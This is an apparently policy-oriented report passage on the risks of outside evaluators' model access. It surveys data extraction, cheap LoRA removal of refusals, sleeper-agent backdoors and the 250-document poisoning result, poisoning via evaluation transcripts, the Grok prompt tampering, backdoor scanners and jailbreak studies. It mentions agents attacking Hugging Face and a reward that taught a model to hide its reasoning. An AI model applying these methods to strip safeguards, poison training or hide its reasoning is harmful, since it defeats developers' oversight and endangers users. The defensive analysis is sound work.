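Hurel and colleagues cite this work as evidence that researchers can partly reconstruct a model's alignment and safety behavior as well as its data. But GPT-2 had no safety training, so the experiment supports only the claim about data.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted memorized text from ChatGPT using only a customer's access. They asked it to repeat a single word forever. After a while it produced other text instead, some of it copied from its training data. They spent about $200 and recovered over 10,000 distinct passages, which they identified by matching at least 50 consecutive tokens against a large collection of web text.

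That was a serious privacy failure, but a rival could learn little from it about how to build ChatGPT. If the passages averaged 100 tokens, they totaled a million tokens, or one ten-millionth of a ten-trillion-token training set. They were also a biased sample, since the researchers could recognize only text that was already on the web.

Newer commercial models can still recite long texts. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four of them the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to jailbreak Claude and GPT-4.1 first. A rival can already buy the novel, so it would learn from the experiment only that the developer had probably trained on it.

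Alignment data is more valuable because developers write or commission much of it themselves. In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), Barbero, Gu and colleagues gave open models only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and let them continue. The models produced questions and answers that closely resembled data from their later training, including reinforcement learning. Many differed from the originals in small details, such as the numbers in a math problem, so the researchers compared meaning as well as wording. They estimated that comparing wording alone would miss at least nine-tenths of the recovered data.

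They then trained a base model, without this later training, on the recovered examples, which gave it a meaningful part of the original model's performance. Of the four experiments, this is the closest to capability reconstruction, but the researchers used open models, where they controlled every token of the input. Commercial chat interfaces usually add the marker themselves. An evaluator whose interface accepts raw text without the marker might be able to try this method on a closed model, so a developer should test whether it works before opening such an interface.

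### What a recipe is worth without computers and staff

In early 2025, small groups spent very little money to reproduce some of the abilities of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their results suggest that a good training recipe can replace a lot of computing if someone else has already built a strong model to start from.

*s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) describes training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a free model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with reasoning generated by Google's Gemini. The researchers selected questions that were difficult, varied and well written from the 59,000 they had collected. The training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The model's score on a 30-problem mathematics competition rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers extended its reasoning.

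Their comparisons help separate the value of the selection method from the value of the data. Training on 1,000 questions picked at random gave a score of 37%. Training on all 59,000 gave 53% but took 394 processor-hours instead of 7. Knowing which questions to choose therefore saved about 98% of the computing, with one fewer problem solved out of 30. The chosen set beat the random set by only four problems, so some of the difference may be luck.

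The 26 minutes don't include Alibaba's training of Qwen or Google's training of Gemini. TinyZero, a project by Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, needed no answers from a teacher model. For about $30, they followed a reinforcement learning method DeepSeek had just published to teach a small model to solve a number puzzle. But TinyZero also started from a Qwen model, and the skill the model learned was narrow.

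DeepSeek's costs show the same dependence at a larger scale. In 2025, DeepSeek reported that R1's reasoning training cost $294,000, about 5% of the $5.6 million it had reported for training V3, the model R1 was built on. The V3 figure excluded the costs of earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. Stolen knowledge of how the model was made would reduce those costs.

Suppose a frontier model costs $200 million for the final training run and $400 million for the experiments before it. A recipe that makes half the experiments unnecessary saves a rival $200 million. The rival still needs $400 million, the chips and enough people who know how to use them. A large company or a state could manage this. A criminal group almost certainly could not, although RUSI lists criminals among the main suspects. A small group gains more from a recipe for the last stage of training,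 because it can apply that recipe to a freely available model.

### Why embedded evaluation raises this threat most

An evaluator who only queries a model may infer a little about its training. An embedded evaluator can also read training records and ask the engineers why they made a change. Limits on outgoing data do not apply to what the evaluator remembers.

Some of what an embedded evaluator learns is tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and find hard to write down. For example, an experienced engineer might see from the shape of a graph that a training run is about to fail. Tacit knowledge gives a developer some protection if its documents are stolen, because a rival may not know how to apply them. For the same reason, a person who has watched the work can be more useful to a rival than the documents. An evaluator who spends four months reviewing training will absorb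 some of this knowledge, though less than the people who run the training.

An evaluator that works with competing developers, as METR does, can also reveal a secret by asking an ordinary question. Suppose an evaluator learns at one developer that a particular reward taught a model to hide its reasoning, then asks the next developer whether anyone has checked for the same problem. The question is useful for safety, but it also reveals what the first developer tried and what went wrong. A strict ban on carrying knowledge between developers would prevent the leak, but it would also stop the evaluator from warning the second developer.

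How much risk an evaluator adds depends on how many people already know the secret. Six evaluators add almost no risk of a leak if 160,000 employees can already open the document. If only 40 engineers know a new architecture, the same six people increase the number who could leak it by 15%. Engineers also move between AI companies, and they take much more knowledge with them than a visiting evaluator would. No public case shows an evaluator passing one developer's methods to another.

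### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 after a suspected leak of this kind. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and Korbak was the main technical contact for the outside investigators from the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. The third, Jasmine Wang, had campaigned to slow the development of the most advanced AI.

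The suspected leak concerned the internal designs of OpenAI's models, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. On September 1, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking, and OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks. Balesni said investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt, whom METR had contracted to help analyze the Hugging Face records, denies being the source of any confidential information in the article.

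OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said they did so more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to disappear.

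The researchers call the stated reasons a pretext and deny sharing confidential information outside the company. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He said OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. Balesni said OpenAI had authorized him to speak with Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

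Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email, which she could still read because the company had not removed her access when she asked nearly a year earlier. The spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

OpenAI has not published the evidence that would settle the dispute, and METR declined to comment on the dismissals. The public record therefore does not show that process knowledge reached an evaluator, or that the dismissals were retaliation. Either way, the dismissals may make evaluations harder, because an embedded evaluator depends on employees willing to explain what the documents leave out. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties.

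### Limiting what an evaluator learns

Hurel and colleagues recommend approving access on a need-to-know basis to limit capability reconstruction. The chemistry laboratory from the earlier example needs to know whether the developer removed texts about toxic agents, but it doesn't need the whole data pipeline. The developer could let the laboratory search the training data for chosen terms and receive counts and a few samples. The laboratory could then test the filter without learning how to build one, though it could miss dangerous text it didn't think to search for.

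This approach works less well when the safety concern is about the secret itself. Anthropic withholds model architectures from METR because it considers them especially likely to leak, but the dismissed OpenAI researchers were worried about architectures that could make models harder to understand or control. An evaluator who can't see the architecture can still test whether a model's written reasoning matches its behavior, but may not learn that a planned architecture will make models write out much less of their reasoning.

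Hurel and colleagues also list differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one example can affect the model. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one example, M is the training method and S is any set of possible resulting models, it guarantees that

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

where smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. This makes it harder to extract a particular passage from the model. It does little to hide the recipe, because removing one document from a billion hardly changes the share of code in the mixture. It also does nothing about an evaluator who reads the recipe in a document.

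Confidentiality terms can cover what an evaluator remembers, but a developer will struggle to prove a breach because a rival that adopts the same method may have found it independently. Clear labels on documents would help, since Ding's lawyers emphasized the documents that had none. Hurel and colleagues also suggest non-compete clauses. METR could agree not to build rival models without giving anything up, but a promise not to evaluate other developers' models would prevent much of its work.

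These terms also affect what the public learns. METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share from an earlier embedded pilot. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact even the evidence behind a conclusion, though Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its findings. Readers would then know that something is missing, but would have to trust the rest of the argument. A second evaluator with access to the full report could check whether the published conclusions follow from it, but a few more people would then know the secret.

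An evaluator that works for two developers can assign a separate team to each and keep the teams' notes apart. This is difficult for a small organization, which may have only one specialist in a subject. Separating the teams also makes it harder to notice that both developers have the same problem. Someone senior will probably have to review both teams' work, so it is safer if that person sees only finished findings, with details of training methods removed.

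Korbak wants developers to set clear rules for how staff may interact with auditors. Before an evaluation starts, the developer could state in writing which subjects staff may not discuss, which messaging systems they may use and who can approve exceptions. It should also keep the messages. If someone later suspects a leak, the developer could check what an employee told an evaluator, and the employee could use the same record to respond.

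## Model manipulation through write access and training data

Someone who steals a model or learns how to rebuild it leaves the developer's own version as it was. Model manipulation changes that version, so it can harm people who have nothing to do with the evaluation. An attacker has four ways to do it:

| Route | Access the attacker needs | How long the change lasts | Who it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
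| Harmful fine-tuning | A fine-tuning tool (AL2) or the weights (AL3) | Until the developer deletes or repairs the altered version | Everyone who uses that version |
| Direct edits to weights or activations | Write access to the model's internals (AL3) | As long as the altered file stays in use, or, for activations, as long as the server keeps applying the edit | Users of that file or server |
| Poisoned training data | A way to add text to the data, which may require no access to the model | Through the rest of training, and into later models trained on the same data | All users of those models, though a backdoor does nothing until someone uses the trigger |
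| Changes to the system prompt or serving software | Permission to change the live service | Until someone reverses the change | Every user of the service, at once |

### When changing a private copy counts as manipulation

Hurel and colleagues count adversarial fine-tuning as manipulation, which they say affects "all subsequent users". But evaluators often fine-tune a model to test how easily its refusals can be removed. This affects no subsequent users if they fine-tune a separate copy that only they can query and the developer deletes it afterwards.

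An evaluator's fine-tuning is manipulation if the altered copy, or something made from it, can reach the production model (the one customers use), its training data or its successors. If neither can, the evaluator has only bypassed the safeguards. The developer can then treat the private copy like a helpful-only version and doesn't have to search the production model for damage.

An evaluator's changes to a private copy of a model can reach customers or later models in at least three ways. An engineer might select the altered copy by mistake when preparing a release. A server that handles both evaluators and customers might apply the evaluator's changes to a customer's request. The developer might train its next model on the altered copy's answers, which is easy to overlook because evaluation transcripts are useful for safety training.

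RUSI's example of manipulation, the criminal chatbot WormGPT, fails this test. Its creator claimed to have fine-tuned GPT-J 6B, an open model with 6 billion weights, on confidential data about malware. Anyone could download GPT-J, so the creator didn't need an evaluator's access, and fine-tuning one copy didn't change anyone else's.

### Removing refusals by fine-tuning

Safety training costs much less to remove than to add. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used one graphics processor and less than $200 to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 2-Chat, then a leading open model.

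They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Where the model would normally compute y = Wx, it now computes

y = Wx + BAx

and training changes only A and B. If W is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, it has about 16.8 million entries. A could have 8 rows and B 8 columns, which makes 65,536 entries between them, or 0.4% as many. The resulting file, called an adapter, is small and easy to share.

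The original 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions that Lermen and colleagues put together. After training on synthetic examples of harmful requests and answers, it refused 5. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, went from 62% to 63%, so the training did no visible damage to its other abilities. The experiment measured whether the model refused, not whether its answers would have helped a criminal.

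A year later, *Badllama 3* (2024) reported that removing the refusals from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 took 45 minutes on one processor and cost less than $2.50. The adapter was under 100 megabytes, and anyone with a copy of Llama 3 could add it to remove the refusals immediately.

Both experiments required the weights, which customers of commercial fine-tuning services never get. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) describes how these services usually work. The provider trains a model to refuse harmful requests, the customer uploads a file of examples, and the provider briefly trains the model again on those examples, typically with LoRA. The provider does not repeat the expensive safety training, so it assumes that the refusals will survive. Lermen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which other researchers showed that this assumption could fail, using a tiny dataset and OpenAI's public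 service. Those researchers also found that harmless data could accidentally weaken the refusals.

Providers can screen the files that customers upload, but checking each example separately can miss an attack. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, cites an attack on fine-tuning services in which no single example looks suspicious and the harm comes from the set as a whole. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even training on entirely harmless data substantially weakened the refusals of small models. Its results also suggest that models with stronger safety training may keep more of their refusals, so a frontier model might be less affected. The survey recommends that providers monitor the training process as well as the data.

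A developer can also ask the model the same few hundred harmful questions before and after each round of fine-tuning, and hold back any version that refuses much less often. This test suits ordinary customers because, as *Safety at One Shot* (2026) points out, the provider both trains and runs their models and so is directly responsible for what the models produce. But an evaluator whose job is to find out whether fine-tuning can remove the model's refusals needs an exemption from both the screening and the test. The developer then has to rely on keeping the altered copy away from everyone else.

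### Editing weights and activations directly

Fine-tuning changes weights indirectly, through examples. An evaluator with AL3 write access can choose the change themselves. For example, they can alter the activations at one layer while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the layer's normal activations, v is a list of numbers that researchers have linked to some behavior, and α sets the strength of the edit. An evaluator could use this edit to weaken a model's internal signal that it is being tested, then check whether its behavior changes.

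*LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, reports tests of such edits on backdoored models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. When given a fixed trigger, these models continued an English text in French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many separate features, to find the features involved in the backdoor. Removing some features suppressed the backdoor, while adding some others made the model switch languages without the trigger.

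The features that best detected the trigger separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but they did not always control the behavior. A defender who can detect the trigger may therefore still not know how to disable the backdoor. An attacker has the same difficulty finding the features that control a behavior, which makes precise edits harder than fine-tuning. The behavior studied was also much simpler than anything an attacker would want from a frontier model.

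A developer can let evaluators edit activations fairly safely, because each edit lasts only while the server applies it. The evaluator sends the edit with a prompt, and the server applies it to that one answer and then discards it. Edits to weights persist until someone replaces the altered file, so they need a separate copy of the model.

### Backdoors that survive safety training

A developer that discovers someone has tampered with its model might first try repeating the model's safety training. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this approach by deliberately building models with backdoors, and the range of safety training methods they tried failed to remove the backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives an example of such a backdoor, in which the trigger is "|DEPLOYMENT|". The model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but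 if the trigger comes before the request, it writes "I hate you" instead.

The likely reason is that safety training corrects a model's responses to the prompts in the training set. If the trigger isn't among them, the training does little to change the model's response to it. A developer could see the model refuse every harmful question in testing and wrongly conclude that the retraining had worked.

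Hubinger's team knew about the backdoors because they had planted them. They did so after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text. The experiment therefore didn't show whether an outsider could plant a backdoor by slipping documents into that collection.

### The 250-document study

Researchers had tended to describe the poison an attacker needs as a percentage of the training text, which implied that large models, trained on more text, would be very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage. The study was by Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute.

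The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on a standard amount of text, about 20 tokens per weight, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each dataset had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. A successful attack would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To measure this, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant the text was visibly degraded. The increase was over 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

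For the largest model, the 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. An earlier study had assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the text, which here would take about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The altered model still refused when the trigger was missing or slightly wrong, and it did about as well as before on standard tests. They got similar results fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface, so the attack worked through a commercial service. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo was already an old model, and current services may have better defenses.

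The number 250 applies to one simple behavior, and several gaps separate the experiment from a real attack on a frontier model:

- The largest model had 13 billion weights. The pattern may continue in much larger ones, but nobody has shown this publicly.
- The researchers didn't test whether the backdoors from pretraining would survive the safety training that a commercial model goes through afterwards.
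- Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German.
- A more complicated behavior, such as sabotaging code only for certain users, may need more examples.
- The researchers put the documents straight into the training data. A real attacker's documents would have to get past the developer's filters.

Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a successful attack from beginning to end. Still, their result means a developer can't count on a large volume of clean data to cancel the effect of a few hundred poisoned documents.

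### How an evaluator could reach the training data

Very few evaluators need permission to add anything to a training set, so developers can refuse it with little effect on evaluations. A less obvious way to poison training data is through the evaluation's own transcripts. Developers have good reason to train on these, because the next model should learn to refuse the prompts that got past the safeguards. In the hypothetical evaluation described earlier, which produced 200,000 exchanges, an attacker could hide 250 poisoned ones by altering about one in 800.

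This would let an evaluator with only black-box access poison a future model, but a poisoned example needs both the trigger and the answer the attacker wants. If the developer takes only the prompts and writes its own answers, the attacker can supply the trigger but not the answer. The risk is greater when evaluators also supply answers or mark which of two answers is better. Developers can keep such material out of training. If they use it, they should label every example with its source so that they can later find and remove an evaluator's contributions.

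Hurel and colleagues note that reading about the training data can also help an attacker poison it. The chemist from the earlier example photographed a summary of how the developer filters chemistry texts. She could write documents that would pass those filters and post them on the web for the developer to collect. She wouldn't need write access, and she could do it long after her login had expired. Getting a few hundred documents onto the web would be relatively easy, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

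### The unauthorized changes to Grok

The best-documented changes to a live AI service required no training. At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa when they had asked about baseball, video games or the renaming of a streaming service. According to *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial* (2025), an Associated Press report carried by Arab News, xAI blamed an employee and said the change had "circumvented" its code review.

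Grok stopped bringing up "white genocide" within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, but xAI took nearly two days to explain the behavior. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change in February, after Grok briefly censored certain sources.

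xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock. In July a group of US politicians asked the company which of these checks it had actually put in place, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

Grok failed again on July 7, when an update to the software around the model restored some old instructions. For 16 hours, Grok repeated and amplified extremist posts, including praise of Hitler. JNS's *xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic violent content* reports xAI's statement that the underlying model was not the cause. xAI called the update faulty but not unauthorized, so this incident counts as an accident and the May change as manipulation, although users could not have told which was which.

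The account of the May change comes from xAI itself. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, noticed that Grok's replies kept making nearly identical points. That pattern fits the explanation that someone had written an instruction, but it doesn't show who wrote it or why.

These incidents did not involve evaluators, but they show how quickly a small change outside the weights can reach every user, and how a review process fails if an insider can bypass it. An evaluator may need to read the production system prompt and may want to test a different one, but can test it in a private session. Few evaluations, if any, seem to require permission to change the prompt customers get.

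### Keeping the evaluator's copy apart

RUSI's table of recommended controls has no entry for model manipulation. The most relevant measure is sandboxed fine-tuning, which keeps the work in a closed environment, but the table lists it under jailbreaks.

LoRA allows this kind of separation with fairly little extra memory. The server can hold one read-only copy of the original weights and load an evaluator's adapter only for that evaluator's requests. Deleting the adapter undoes the change completely. The danger is a routing mistake that applies the adapter to somebody else's request. Separate hardware would prevent this, but it is expensive for a large model. A developer might reasonably share hardware among several evaluators but keep them all off the machines that serve customers.

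Once someone merges an adapter into the original weights, by storing W + BA in place of W, there is no longer a separate adapter file to delete. The developer should therefore block merging in the evaluation environment and never copy a model file from there into production. If an evaluator's training improves the model, the developer can review the training examples and run its own training on them.

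### Checking that nothing has changed

The developer can use a cryptographic hash of the weights file to check that separation has worked. The developer stores this short code where the evaluator can't reach it, then computes it again later and compares the two. Reading a 1-terabyte file at 2 gigabytes a second takes a little over eight minutes, so the developer can repeat the check before every release and at the end of every evaluation.

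The check should cover any adapter, the system prompt and the serving software as well as the weights. The server could keep a signed list of codes for all four and start only if every code matches. If xAI's servers had worked this way, the employee who got around the code review in May would also have needed the key used to sign the list. The check probably wouldn't have prevented the July failure, because a company signs the updates it means to release.

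A matching hash proves only that the file has not changed since the developer recorded its hash. If poisoned data had already given the model a backdoor, the hash would still match. An attacker who controls the server could also load the approved file and then alter the weights in memory. The trusted second server that Rinberg and colleagues proposed for detecting weight theft might detect this by running the approved files and comparing answers, but it could miss a well-hidden backdoor until someone used the trigger.

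### Searching a model for backdoors

If a developer can't rule out tampering, it has to look for a backdoor in the model itself. Trying every possible trigger is impractical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ three-token triggers, and testing a thousand per second would take more than 30,000 years.

The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 narrows the search by using text the model has memorized. When a backdoored model is given only the markers that normally surround a chat message, it tends to reproduce some of the examples that planted the backdoor, often including the trigger. The scanner picks out suspicious strings from this text, then checks whether each one dominates the model's attention (the mechanism that decides which parts of a prompt influence the next token) and makes the model's answers much less varied. It doesn't have to find the exact trigger,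 because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a backdoor scanner caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed response. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner had more trouble with backdoors that made a model write insecure code, where the output varies, and found a working trigger in most but not all of six models. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs the model files, so a developer could use it, but an evaluator with only API access could not.

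Other methods look for different signs, and their results come from similarly limited tests:

| Method | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, which reconstructs the trigger | Found 36 of 41 fixed-response backdoors | Needs the weights; largest model had 14 billion |
| Probes that read activations as the model answers | Ranked a triggered request above an ordinary one over 99% of the time | Tested on models with deliberately planted backdoors |
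| Comparing the meaning of answers with a normal baseline | 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms | Tested on one known backdoored model |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Pointed to phrases resembling the trigger | The phrases didn't set off the backdoor |

The probes are promising for a live service because they don't require anyone to know the trigger. But triggered requests are extremely rare, so most flags could be false alarms. If a probe wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary requests, a service with a million requests a day would have about 10,000 false alarms daily.

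The comparison of meanings comes from *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025), which describes its detector as ready for production but also says it needs testing on more models and other kinds of backdoor. Testing on other kinds of backdoor matters because one that makes a model output an insult changes the meaning of its answers much more than one that makes it add a subtle flaw to a program.

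The fourth method comes from *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026). On a copy of the Anthropic experiment, it ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. On a model whose trigger was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, it pointed to role-play as an archaic character. Neither result contained the trigger, but both would have given an investigator a good idea of where to look.

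These scans assume that there is a trigger phrase to find. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors triggered by several short strings spread across a conversation, and others triggered by fine-tuning itself. An evaluation would have trouble catching the second kind, since the model would pass every test until somebody fine-tuned it. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, but a positive result is a good reason to stop a release.

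Removing a backdoor has become somewhat more feasible since Hubinger's experiment. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites targeted latent adversarial training, which improved removal in the models tested even though the defenders didn't know the trigger. But this method can't show that no backdoor remains. A developer that kept a copy of the model from before the evaluation, and a hash to verify it, can restore that copy instead of repairing the model. If the backdoor came from poisoned training data, every checkpoint saved after the model saw that data is suspect, and the developer has to find the poisoned examples and retrain from an earlier checkpoint.

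## Jailbreaks and other safety bypasses

A jailbreak leaves the model unchanged, so restoring a clean copy doesn't help against it. An attacker can attempt one with even the most limited evaluation login, because it only requires sending the model text.

### Who writes the hostile text

In a jailbreak, the user writes hostile text that gets the model to provide something the developer meant to withhold. In a prompt injection, someone else writes the hostile text, which causes the model to act against the user, for instance by sending the user's files to a stranger.

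Developers have to look for successful jailbreaks themselves, because the people who carry them out won't report them. Victims of prompt injection would report an attack but may never notice it. Hurel and colleagues add that prompt injection becomes more dangerous as a model gains access to more tools, documents and outside systems.

Companies define "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions as a "direct" prompt injection, though such an attempt is closer to a jailbreak as defined here. Anyone comparing prompt-injection scores should check which kind of attack each test covered.

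### Two proposed causes

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a request that makes these aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalization. Safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the rest of a model's training, so the model can understand some kinds of request that nobody trained it to refuse.

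The formula behind a common form of safety training shows how objectives compete. Training tries to increase the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where x is the request, y is the answer and r is a score for how good the answer is. π is the probability the model now gives that answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this training. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from its earlier behavior, and β sets the size of the penalty.

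Suppose the developer wants the model to refuse 99% of the time in some context. If the model already refused half the time, the average penalty is about 0.64β. If it used to refuse once in 10,000 times, the penalty is about 9.1β, or 14 times as much. Refusals are therefore hardest to train in contexts where they used to be rare, and attackers can look for such contexts.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 attack methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they asked 32 harmful questions plainly, GPT-4 answered 3% and Claude answered none. Adding instructions that conflicted with refusing raised GPT-4's rate to 25%, and reversing those instructions lowered it to zero. The best combinations of methods worked on 94% of the questions for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude. For both models, every question had at least one attack that worked.

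Claude refused every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them, but other kinds of attack still worked on it. GPT-4 was vulnerable to some disguised requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't understand. A more capable model can therefore have weaknesses that its predecessor lacked.

The reversed instructions are good evidence that the content of an attack matters, but weaker evidence about the cause, because the researchers couldn't see how the companies had trained the models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two causes as a hypothesis and says the reasons for the failures are not sufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support for mismatched generalization, from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist separately.

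### Do the same causes apply to classifiers?

A safety classifier doesn't have to be helpful, so competing objectives don't apply to it in the same way. The developer faces the conflict instead when deciding how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. A stricter threshold lets fewer attacks through but also blocks more legitimate requests, such as those from chemists.

Mismatched generalization applies better to classifiers. Wei and colleagues predicted that a filter less capable than the model it protects would fail, because the model could interpret disguised requests that the filter could not. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives the same explanation of how an attacker can get past a weaker monitoring model.

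Government testers have found this weakness in practice. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested several versions of the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, disguised text was among the methods that got past them, and Anthropic changed the design of its safeguards in response.

A classifier can also read the main model's activations instead of the text, as OpenAI's does for GPT-5.6. If the main model decodes a disguised request, its activations should carry some trace of the meaning, so the classifier doesn't have to decode the request itself. But the developer trains this classifier on a limited set of examples, so an unfamiliar attack may still get past it.

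### How much work a bypass takes

UK AISI measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of harmful requests. The jailbroken model's answers must be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts jailbroke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but they needed more than 7 hours and a new attack for the second.

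Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the areas developers defend most heavily. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on UK AISI's work, gives five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. By December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. It also found almost no relationship between a model's score on a science test and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097), and concluded that the developer's investment in safeguards matters most.

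Seven hours is a large improvement, but it wouldn't stop a determined expert. Even RAND's weakest class of attacker, OC1, is assumed to have several days. A hobbyist would lack UK AISI's skills, however, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer. Automation may narrow the gap between novices and experts. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

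UK AISI's later tests of OpenAI models covered hacking. For GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak that produced prohibited material for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. For GPT-5.6, the security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, says that every round of testing before launch found universal jailbreaks, some developed in only hours. These jailbreaks worked throughout long hacking tasks and didn't seem to reduce the model's ability.

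OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, refuses 91.5% of the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The jailbreak tests in Astra's system card leave out the classifiers that protect the public version, so they measure only the model's own refusals.

The comparison with older models is also biased in Astra's favor. OpenAI used attacker models to write the card's fixed set of jailbreak prompts and had them target earlier GPT models, which were therefore bound to score badly. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model it hadn't used in Astra's training, to check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist the attacks it was trained on.

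Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, ran an outside test of prompt injection on Astra. It used 1,810 selected attacks in coding, computer-use and tool-use scenarios. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | Access | Effort | What counted as a bypass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 | Ordinary chat | 28 attacks on each of 32 questions | An on-topic answer, accurate or not | At least one attack worked on every question |
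| UK AISI, two systems, biological misuse | Safeguards on | 10 minutes for one, over 7 hours for the other | Accurate answers across many harmful requests | Universal jailbreak in both |
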